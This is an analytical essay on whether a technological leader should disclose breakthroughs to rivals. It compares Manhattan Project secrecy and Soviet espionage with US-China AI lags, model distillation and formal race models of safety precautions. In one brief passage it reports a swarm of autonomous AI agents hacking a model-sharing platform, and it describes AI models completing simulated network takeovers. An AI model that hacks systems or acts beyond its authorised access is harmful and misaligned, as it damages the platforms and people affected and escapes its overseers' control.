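On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States government published a book about how it had made the bomb. Groves had commissioned it from Smyth before the bombings. It described the laboratories, the production sites, and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report* (2014). Anyone could buy it from the government printer for 35 cents.

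The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, finds two motives behind the Smyth Report. The civilian scientists wanted Americans to have the facts they needed as voters. The military wanted everyone who had worked on the project to know what they could and could not talk about. To write the report, Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman had to create the first rules for declassifying nuclear information.

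Under those rules Groves kept the details secret but released the outline, including which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how. He reasoned that the outline would soon be in the newspapers anyway. Critics at the time thought the outline needed protecting more than the details, because anyone who knew which methods worked could find the details for themselves.

The Soviet government quickly had the book translated. In 1948 an American physicist, Arnold Kramish, compared the Russian version with the two American ones. The Army had printed about 1,000 copies in August, and Princeton University Press had published a tidier edition in September. Between the two, someone cut a sentence disclosing that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running. The Russian translators said they had worked from the Princeton edition, and mostly they had, but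 their version included the missing sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that the Soviets had probably noticed everything the Americans had hoped they would miss. Wellerstein, like Bostrom, concludes that visible concealment attracts attention. The sentence was not cut everywhere, since a reader of Wellerstein's blog found it in the 1945 British edition and in a 1947 reprint by the American government's own printer.

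The careful translation shows that the Soviets thought Smyth's book worth having, but not that their first test would have come later without it. Soviet physicists already had stolen American papers, so the project's leaders knew a good deal of what Smyth outlined. The book may have been more useful to people lower down, because managers could show stolen papers to very few people but could give a published book to any engineer. Copies even reached a labour camp, where the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read one, and he lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

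### What the hydrogen bomb tests gave away

A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb can be hundreds of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. In 1952, as the United States prepared to test the first thermonuclear device, some of its advisers wanted to stop and think about what Moscow would learn from the test.

In 1952 the State Department's Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer and including Vannevar Bush, recommended postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test. It argued that the test would be impossible to hide. The explosion would remove any Soviet doubt that the weapon could work, spur the Soviet programme, and scatter debris that Soviet scientists might collect and study. Waiting would also leave room for the two countries to agree never to test such a weapon. Each could check the other's compliance from a distance, because it would detect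 any large explosion. The panel added that the test was due just before a presidential election, and that the next president would have to live with the results.

Truman's government went ahead with the test on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with a thermonuclear component in August 1953 and a much more powerful type in November 1955. Although this looks like the race the panel had feared, the Soviet programme began before the American test. The Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, four weeks after Truman announced the American one, and its theorists had started earlier. The device it tested in 1953 was well advanced by the time of the American test. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of debris from that test, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the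 drain. There is little documented evidence that the test gave Moscow technical help. It may have added urgency, and it ended the chance of a ban before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to one.

France shows what happens when a rival has the right idea and only needs to single it out from the others. By 1967 it had been public knowledge for 15 years that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had all tested one. French physicists still had several competing ideas and had not agreed on which to pursue. One of them, Michel Carayol, had found the right approach that April but had not persuaded his colleagues. According to a later account by the French physicist Pierre Billaud, the British defence scientist William Cook let a French attaché in London know in September that the French were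 on the right path. France tested its first thermonuclear bomb eleven months later, on 24 August 1968.

The French already had the idea, so Cook did not need to hand over a design. His hint let them stop arguing and put everyone on it. President Charles de Gaulle was already pressing for a test in 1968, so the money and the priority were in place as well. Without the hint, the French would presumably have got there by trying their ideas one after another, so it saved them however long that would have taken. Still, of all the disclosures in this history, it had the most effect for its length, and outsiders could not see it happen.

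### How long rivals take to match an AI breakthrough

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning model" that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI published the model's scores and said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding successful attempts. It did not disclose the detailed training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, on 20 January 2025. This was four months after the preview and under seven weeks after the release of the full version of o1.

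DeepSeek also used less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations, against a guess of ten times as many for o1. But DeepSeek had not caught up with OpenAI. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, a few weeks before R1 came out.

DeepSeek's researchers probably learned from OpenAI's preview where to put their effort. But in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning method it later used in R1. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If that is right, some of DeepSeek's speed came from access to American models and had little to do with knowing that reasoning models worked. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program that largely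 solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, is a clearer case. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public.

A single breakthrough is an unreliable guide to the overall gap between American and Chinese AI, and published estimates of that gap measure different things. Epoch AI compares the release dates of models with similar scores on its index of many tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the estimate from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the one from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* give two more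 estimates.

| Who measured | Published | What they compared | Chinese shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Running index | Release dates of models with equal overall scores | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About eight months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed frontier models | Four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 |
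| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Scores on one benchmark, LiveBench | 3 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Index scores of the best public model on each side | 47 points against 65 |

The last two rows are not lags, since a 3 per cent difference in score could represent a few weeks or many months of progress, depending on how hard the last few points are to win. The other three estimates all put China roughly half a year behind, but CAISI thought the gap was widening and AISI thought it was closing.

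All of these estimates use public release dates. American developers often hold back their best models for months, so the true lead is longer, perhaps by two months according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* But the public date is the right one for measuring the effect of a disclosure, because a rival cannot react to a model it has not heard of.

Claude Mythos offers a sharper test because its maker, Anthropic, predicted how soon rivals would catch up. When it announced the model in spring 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match its hacking abilities in six to 12 months, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports. Its American rivals were much quicker. AISI runs a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, and by May an updated Mythos had completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to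 R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. Only Mythos completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. By July OpenAI had GPT-5.6, which beat the original Mythos Preview on a test called ExploitBench.

The announcement of Mythos does not explain this. A large training run might take three months, by Epoch AI's illustrative figure, and AISI first tested Mythos only in April, so GPT-5.5 must have been under way before OpenAI's staff could read about Mythos in public. The two companies had similar resources and were working towards similar capabilities, and one reached them slightly sooner.

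Chinese developers have taken longer. In July the security firm Semgrep found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Code at spotting one common type of software flaw. But Semgrep's technology chief told SC Media that turning a flaw into a working attack was the more important skill, and that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos there. In late November, more than seven months after AISI first tested Mythos, Tom's Hardware still judged that Chinese releases fell short, especially in cybersecurity. The Chinese lag on this skill is therefore already longer than the usual half-year.

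### How far the lag depends on computing power

R1 and Mythos may differ because they proved different things. Reasoning models were largely a training idea that a competent team could try with modest hardware. If a capability comes mostly from scale, a rival learns from the proof that it needs to buy more chips, which Chinese companies have trouble doing.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to its *AI data centers*. Huawei doesn't publish the site's capacity, so the researchers counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power they could serve and then estimated the chips inside, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes. They estimated the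 equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028.

China has plenty of electricity, but a Chinese site with as much power as an American one would do only about 40 per cent of the computing, because its chips are less efficient. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that spare power does not help the country as a whole much without advanced chips and memory to use it.

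Chinese AI companies also rent chips abroad, so comparing two buildings doesn't show how much computing power each country's companies have. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including rented chips. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. If China doubled its computing power while America's stayed the same, the lead would shrink by about that much.

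The measured gap is only about half of 13 months, and the difference is the best available estimate of what Chinese companies gain by following. The Institute for Progress attributes all of it to distillation. ChinaTalk thinks other kinds of following contribute too, such as adopting efficiency techniques that American companies have already proven, or buying the same training data months later at a fraction of the price. Part of the gain comes from just knowing that something can be done, but nobody has measured that part separately. The calculation also assumes that computing power explains everything else, which would be wrong if Chinese engineers were getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI doubts that they are, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and tend to have the best researchers.

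Epoch AI also doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could learn what worked by watching the Americans. Copying also goes both ways, since American companies read Chinese papers.

Events may soon show more clearly how much proof alone helps a rival. In autumn 2026 Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers made their models harder to distil. Chinese researchers can still see what the best American models do, so they still have proof of what is possible. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could nevertheless grow to as much as nine months. If it does, proof of feasibility was not the main thing keeping Chinese companies close.

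## What spies have already told the rival

Soviet agents had been reporting on the bomb since 1941, but Truman assumed at Potsdam that Stalin was ignorant of it, and he never changed his mind. In a 1959 interview, which Gordin quotes in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, he said that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon". The case for silence usually makes the same assumption about the rival.

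Telling a rival about a technology it already knows about gives away little, and the rival will take silence as a sign of distrust. But silence protects a real lead if the rival doesn't know, and the leader has to guess which is the case. Suppose the leader would gain 10 units of goodwill by telling an informed rival and lose 30 units of advantage by telling an ignorant one. It should then expect to gain from disclosure only if it thinks the chance that the rival already knows is above three in four, and few governments think their own security is that bad.

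### What Moscow knew by July 1945

Soviet physicists had the basic idea without any spies. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. They worked from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should.

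That October, John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five, passed on the report of Britain's MAUD Committee. The committee had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that producing it might take two or three years. Moscow did nothing with the report; the German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap.

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that there was an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and nobody was citing his own paper on the spontaneous fission of uranium. He wrote to Stalin about it. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* credits the letter with changing Stalin's mind after he had doubted his own agents. Holloway instead points to reports of German work on a bomb, which arrived by a separate route, and to the physicist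 Abram Ioffe, who drafted the order for a research project, which Stalin signed that September. Whichever account is right, Flyorov had correctly inferred the American project from the secrecy around it.

The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German communist physicist who had taken refuge in Britain and joined the American project. While at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he supplied a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its components and main dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He also reported how often plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium.

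Ted Hall, an American physicist who volunteered at 19, passed on the design as well. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what the episode implies for AI, describes other agents who supplied plant designs, data on a Canadian reactor, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. Historians identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019). Soviet spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees but delivered about 10,000 pages.

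Shortly before Potsdam, Beria received a summary of several agents' reports. The agents expected the Americans to test a plutonium bomb on 10 July, with the force of 5,000 tons of explosive. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was several times stronger. Stalin apparently saw the summary on his way to the conference, though Holloway isn't certain.

So Soviet intelligence had some information on the bomb's existence, power, timing and method, but it had a gap on American intentions. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and believes that Hiroshima shocked him. American intentions were the main subject on which Truman could still have told Stalin something new, and accounts differ on whether he did.

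Stalin could also see that his allies had deliberately left him out. On 7 August Molotov told the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, "You Americans can keep a secret when you want to." Harriman noticed something like a smirk and concluded that the bomb had been no secret. The exclusion had also helped motivate Hall to spy. He told Soviet intelligence that Moscow ought to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail the Soviets at a peace conference. He later claimed that he had meant to reveal only the bomb's existence, but at the time he also wanted Moscow to follow the progress of the work.

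### How Kurchatov used and checked the material

Kurchatov first saw the stolen papers in late 1942. He thought that very good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had supposed. But Soviet intelligence planted false documents and had to expect its enemies to do the same. Stalin told Kurchatov to verify the material personally.

Kurchatov also had to hide the stolen intelligence. He shared some of it with Khariton, who ran the bomb laboratory, but steered most of his other scientists towards answers without telling them how he knew. They thought he had remarkable intuition, or that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems. Because nobody could cite a stolen result, the teams had to work it out again, which also checked that it was right.

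The designs from Fuchs and Hall matched, which made it less likely that the FBI had planted either. Soviet physicists had a design of their own, but Khariton told The Independent that they decided to copy the American one first because it had already worked. The explosions in New Mexico and at Nagasaki were better evidence that the stolen design was sound than further spying could have provided.

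Stolen material on the hydrogen bomb was much less useful. In 1948 Fuchs handed over what Los Alamos had concluded two years earlier. He could have passed on only the mistaken assumptions and unfinished calculations of Edward Teller's group, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Moscow set up two teams and showed his material to one of them. Sakharov, on the other team, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

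### How much time the spies saved

Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, so the spies saved two or three years. Gordin thinks they may have saved no time, though they "surely saved much uncertainty". A US congressional committee, quoted in Time's *SPIES*, decided that Fuchs alone had done "greater damage than any other spy" in the history of nations.

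The estimates differ partly because a design was only one of the things the project lacked. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with plutonium delayed him. They included a year's shutdown of the first production reactor, which the stolen design could not help repair. According to Khariton, Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the earlier, experimental reactor. This makes the spies look less important. But the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so a project that had to rely on the simpler uranium bomb could not have tested one before then. Holloway's figure looks about right if the project would have had to wait for uranium without the stolen plutonium design, but too high if Soviet physicists would soon have designed a plutonium bomb themselves.

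Historians also disagree about how much work it takes to check stolen information. Gordin stresses how laboriously Soviet scientists tested and adapted what the spies sent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* counters that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, though the paper doesn't specify how much easier.

National and professional pride also affects accounts of how much the spies contributed. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) set out to refute the claim that intelligence officers, rather than physicists, had produced the Soviet bomb. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) objects to the same claim in later Russian publications, but calls the stolen information very valuable.

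Two or three years is a reasonable guess at the time spying saved the Soviet project, but nobody has derived it from a model of that project. Spying could also have mattered by reducing uncertainty, even if it saved no time. According to the essay, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

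### What an official statement adds

A rival has reason to doubt stolen papers even when they are genuine, so an official statement can help it even if the statement contains nothing new. Suppose Kurchatov thought a stolen paper was equally likely to be genuine or planted, and that a genuine paper would always agree with what the Americans later published but a planted one would agree only one time in five. Agreement would then raise the odds that the paper was genuine from even to five to one. A leader who assumes the rival already knows the information can overlook this effect.

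The rival must also trust the official statement, and Moscow may have doubted the Smyth Report. At the end of October 1945, Soviet intelligence sent agents to Denmark to question Bohr, who had worked at Los Alamos (Wilson Center, *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr*, 1945). They met him twice in mid-November. Beria told Stalin that Bohr was worth approaching because he supported the international exchange of science (*Beria’s Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, 1945). Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who had studied nuclear technology for less than a week, asked Bohr 22 questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, thinks Beria deliberately chose a novice because an expert's questions would have shown Bohr how much Moscow knew.

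Bohr revealed little. When asked how many neutrons each splitting atom releases, a figure needed to calculate how much material a bomb requires, he answered "More than 2 neutrons" and said the exact value didn't matter, though it did, and Wellerstein is sure Bohr knew that. He confirmed that the Americans had used two methods to enrich uranium, which anyone could read in the Smyth Report. He spoke at far greater length about international control.

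Kurchatov (1945) reported that Bohr's "categorical answer" on enrichment had completely satisfied the specialist who asked. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* takes this as proof that the interview with Bohr supplied the missing information for the bomb. Wellerstein's reading, that the answer was valuable only to someone who suspected the Smyth Report was false, fits the transcript better. Kurchatov may also have wanted to keep Beria happy. The Soviet spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov later claimed that Bohr had given away secrets, an anecdote that the Federation of American Scientists calls "provably false".

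An announcement can also make politicians act on something their experts have long known. Soviet physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria, preoccupied with the first atomic test, did nothing. When Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb programme the following winter, Beria at once asked for draft decrees. He might have turned to the subject anyway once the atomic test was over, but his covering letter to Stalin argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because the enemy was going to have it.

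### Germany did not know

American secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany, and it seems largely to have worked there. The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, a country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists and secretly recorded them. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, reviews their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German project, suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, said that if the Americans had really done it, they had been very clever in keeping it secret.

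A February 1945 memo from J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, supports this. The FBI was running a radio station that the Germans believed their own agent controlled, and Berlin had used it to ask where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected staff from radiation. The Americans' big plutonium reactors used graphite instead of heavy water, and the Germans asked nothing about enriching uranium, so they seemed to want help with their own reactor.

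The evidence has gaps. The German originals of the recordings are lost, and the scientists may have suspected that someone was listening. Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate part of the German programme, said almost nothing. Heisenberg recalled an official asking him in 1944 about a rumoured American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. German intelligence may therefore have had fragments of information that it never passed on or never believed.

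Hahn mentioned at Farm Hall that British and American journals had published nothing on fission since January 1940. The same silence had alerted Flyorov, but the Germans don't seem to have acted on it. They thought they were ahead, and expected the Allies to want their reactor research after the war. Groves encouraged this confidence. The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, describes how Groves sent Berlin a message through captured agents in 1944 saying that only a few unimportant academics were working on atomic energy. Groves thought the Germans would believe in a small programme more readily than in none.

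Berlin had decided against a full bomb programme by 1942 for its own reasons, so American secrecy did not cause the German failure. It did deprive the Germans of a reason to reconsider. The Soviet Union, then an American ally, did learn the secret, but in 1945 Truman knew only that it had been kept from Germany.

### Distillation and theft in AI

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. China called the accusation "groundless".

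Distillation gives a rival less than theft can. A company that distils another's model can copy much of how that model performs on the kinds of question it asked, but it still needs a capable model and plenty of chips of its own. It does not get the original's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or learn how the developer trained it. It also cannot distil a system that outsiders cannot question, so a rival learns almost nothing this way about what a developer is holding back.

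Stolen weights would give a rival a working copy of a system, even an unreleased one, if the rival had the chips to run it. The rival would not learn from them how to build the next system. Stolen research methods could help with that, but the rival would still need the computing power. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies can most easily pass on simple, abstract ideas and will struggle to pass on "research taste", an experienced scientist's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Stolen ideas become less useful as AI progress depends more on scale.

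In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. This was not a rival stealing a secret, but a government could direct similar agents at a developer's weights. The distillation charges, even if true, show only that Chinese companies have studied models that Americans sell to the public. They don't show whether Beijing knows about the unreleased ones, which an American leader would need to know before deciding whether to disclose them.

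Spying also makes rivals trust each other less when it is discovered. The discovery in 1946 that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for Moscow may have damaged the prospects for international control of the bomb. The effect of the AI accusations is less clear. Twelve days after they appeared, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments had established a dialogue on AI.

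A leader that identifies a rival's spies may have to keep the discovery secret. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet cables, but the government did not prosecute him, partly because it did not want to reveal that it could read the cables. Telling a rival that you know what it has learned can expose a source in the same way.

The leader therefore often has to choose a column of this table without being sure of the row.

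| | Leader discloses | Leader stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival already knows** | It loses little, though it may confirm which stolen papers are genuine. It may gain some goodwill, especially if it also explains its intentions. Truman barely tried this in 1945. | It protects very little, and the rival can see how much its leaders are hiding. Stalin was in this position at Potsdam. |
| **Rival does not know** | The rival gains proof of feasibility or a reason to hurry, and may start or speed up a programme. Any goodwill has to be worth that cost. | It keeps its lead until it uses the technology or someone leaks it, and the rival may wrongly think itself ahead, as the Germans did. The rival may resent the secrecy when it finds out. |

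## How knowing the gap changes a rival's speed and caution

A rival that learns of a technology, whether from spies or an announcement, usually also learns something about how far ahead or behind it is. A laggard that finds it is far behind may give up, or take risks it would otherwise have avoided. A leader that finds a rival close behind may also hurry. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races to work out when each reaction makes sense. In most of them, competitors hurry by skipping precautions, which risks a disaster that hurts everyone, such as an escaped pathogen or an AI system that nobody can control.

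### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to dangerous military technologies in general and adds luck as a factor in the outcome.

Two states compete. Each has a capability x that it cannot change, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a state down, so its performance is x − s. Skipping every precaution adds only 1 to performance, so a larger μ makes the race depend more on capability and less on recklessness.

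The state that performs better is more likely to win. If it leads by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With m at 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and with m at 20 it gives 88 per cent. As m grows without limit, any lead guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues considered only this limiting case.

The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is enmity. A state with an enmity of 0.9 considers a rival's safe victory almost as bad as a disaster.

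The decisiveness of a race depends on how reliably the better performer finishes first, so a race for a decisive technology can still have low decisiveness. A bigger prize makes losing worse, which raises enmity.

### When both states know the gap

In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, a laggard whose capability is Δ below the leader's can win only by undercutting the leader's safety by more than Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, a laggard that undercuts it wins with safety just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the laggard lets the leader win, it expects (1 − η)s. Undercutting therefore gives the laggard a higher payoff only if s is greater than Δ/η. The leader can take precautions up to that point without being undercut, so it chooses s = min(1, Δ/η).

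With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.18 lets the leader choose a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. A gap of 0.72 cuts the risk to 20 per cent, and a gap of 0.9 or more removes it. In a close race, the danger comes from the leader, which drops precautions to stop the laggard from trying to overtake.

### When each state knows only its own capability

A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to consider every level the rival might have. Skipping a few more precautions would let it beat slightly more of these possible rivals, but would make every win more dangerous. These effects balance at s = min(1, x/(1 + η)), where s is the state's level of precaution and x is its capability. Stronger states are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

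Disclosure can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on who is in it. These three pairs all have an enmity of 0.9.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Gap | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 0.18 | 21 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 21 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 50 per cent | None |

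In the top row, a confident leader learns that its rival is right behind it. In the bottom row, a weak leader that had feared a stronger rival learns that it has nothing to fear.

Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, with μ at 2 and enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster is about 38 per cent if both capabilities are public and 30 per cent if they are private. Public information is riskier because a race becomes dangerous when the gap is small, whereas with private information it becomes dangerous only when both states are weak. The winner faces at least an even chance of disaster in 40 per cent of public races and 23 per cent of private ones.

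If neither state knew even its own capability, both would take every precaution at these settings. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern the "curse of too much information". It doesn't always hold. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is lower with public information (42 per cent) than with private (56 per cent). The pattern also weakens with more competitors. With five instead of two at the original settings, the risk rises to about 64 per cent whether information is public or private.

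Emery-Xu and colleagues give a formula for how large μ must be before public information becomes the riskier condition in an extremely decisive race. The journal article and the August 2023 preprint both print it as ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η), which gives 2.84 for an enmity (η) of 0.9. This must be an error, because public information is already riskier at μ = 2. Deriving the formula from the earlier paper's risk formulas gives a square in place of the cube, and a threshold of 1.64. But the corrected formula applies only when μ is at least 1 + η, which is 1.9 here, and the true crossover is at about 1.44. The printed version makes openness look safer than it is across a wide range of races.

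### How decisive a race must be for disclosure to add risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk against decisiveness (m), with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44. Public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6, and less risky below that.

The ranking reverses because states that know they are close react strongly to luck. Two states that know they are level each choose a safety of 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity (η) at 0.9, the risk of disaster is 89 per cent when m is 20, 63 per cent when m is 6 and 26 per cent when m is 3. When m is below about 2.2, they take every precaution, because skipping some would hardly improve their odds of winning.

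A state that doesn't know its rival's capability responds more slowly when luck begins to matter more in the contest. Most of the rivals it might face are not close to it in capability, so a little more luck barely changes its chances of winning, and it goes on skipping precautions. More luck also means that a weak and careless state wins more often.

At the settings in that plot, the two risks are equal again, at about 49.5 per cent each, when m is extremely large. Openness therefore increases risk at those settings only in races that are decisive but not perfectly so. With a larger μ, it increases risk in the extreme case too, as the 38 and 30 per cent averages show.

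Disclosing the gap is therefore the riskier course only if the two sides are bitter enough to think losing almost as bad as a disaster, and small differences in effort nearly settle the race. At m = 6, a state that skips a tenth of its precautions against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent. Nobody has measured m for a real race, so a government can only guess whether disclosure would be riskier.

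An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, suggests a way to guess how decisive the AI race is. The race is not very decisive if researchers don't know which algorithms will lead to powerful AI, but much more decisive if progress comes mainly from applying more computing power to known methods. By that test, the AI race is probably more decisive than the race for the atomic bomb was in 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons. But American companies have an estimated sixteenfold advantage in computing power. If computing power settles the race, the gap should be wide, and in this model it is safe to reveal a wide gap.

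The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also fails for AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser can cause one too, each state relies partly on the other's caution and takes fewer precautions itself. When enmity is 0.9 and both states are ignorant of their capabilities, safety can fall by up to 45 per cent.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft still labelled preliminary, reaches a less reassuring conclusion about wide gaps. It models a race in which both states know who is ahead. In each period, each state may learn more about the technology and decides whether to use it now or wait until it understands it better. The laggard can always try its cruder version immediately, at the risk of a disaster.

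A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why it might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it gambles on a crude version of the technology, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and an 80 per cent chance of losing anyway. If a disaster counts as 1 unit of harm and a loss as η, the expected harm is η from waiting and 0.1 + 0.8η from gambling. The laggard should gamble if η is above 0.5. If the crude version had only a 2 per cent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, η would have to be above 0.83.

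The laggard therefore gambles only if it is both hostile and fairly capable. In that case, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that had caught up could get the same performance more safely. The leader may also rush to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly far behind, the laggard waits, and the wide gap is safer than a tie.

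The models disagree because they give the laggard different chances of winning. In an extremely decisive race, a laggard that is far enough behind can't win however reckless it is, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it always has some chance. A leader that discloses a wide gap would need to know whether its rival will think winning is impossible or only unlikely, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

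### Whether to announce a first success

In these models, competitors either know the gap or don't, and none of them can choose whether to reveal it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) adds this choice. Two firms work on a two-stage project without knowing whether the first stage is possible. Research costs money, so a firm that goes long enough without success concludes that the first stage is probably impossible and quits. A firm that succeeds can publish its solution and collect the reward for the first stage, but publishing lets its rival start on the second.

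Song and Zhao find that a firm publishes an early success and hides a later one. In their numerical example, the reward is 1 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second. A firm that publishes before its rival has succeeded gets the whole first reward and, on average, half of the second, for a total of 1.1. A firm that hides its success gets 1.2 if the rival quits, but expects only 0.6 if the rival also succeeds. Early on, the rival has plenty of time to succeed, so hiding has a lower expected reward than publishing. Later, the rival is about to quit, and publishing would keep it going by proving that the first stage can be done.

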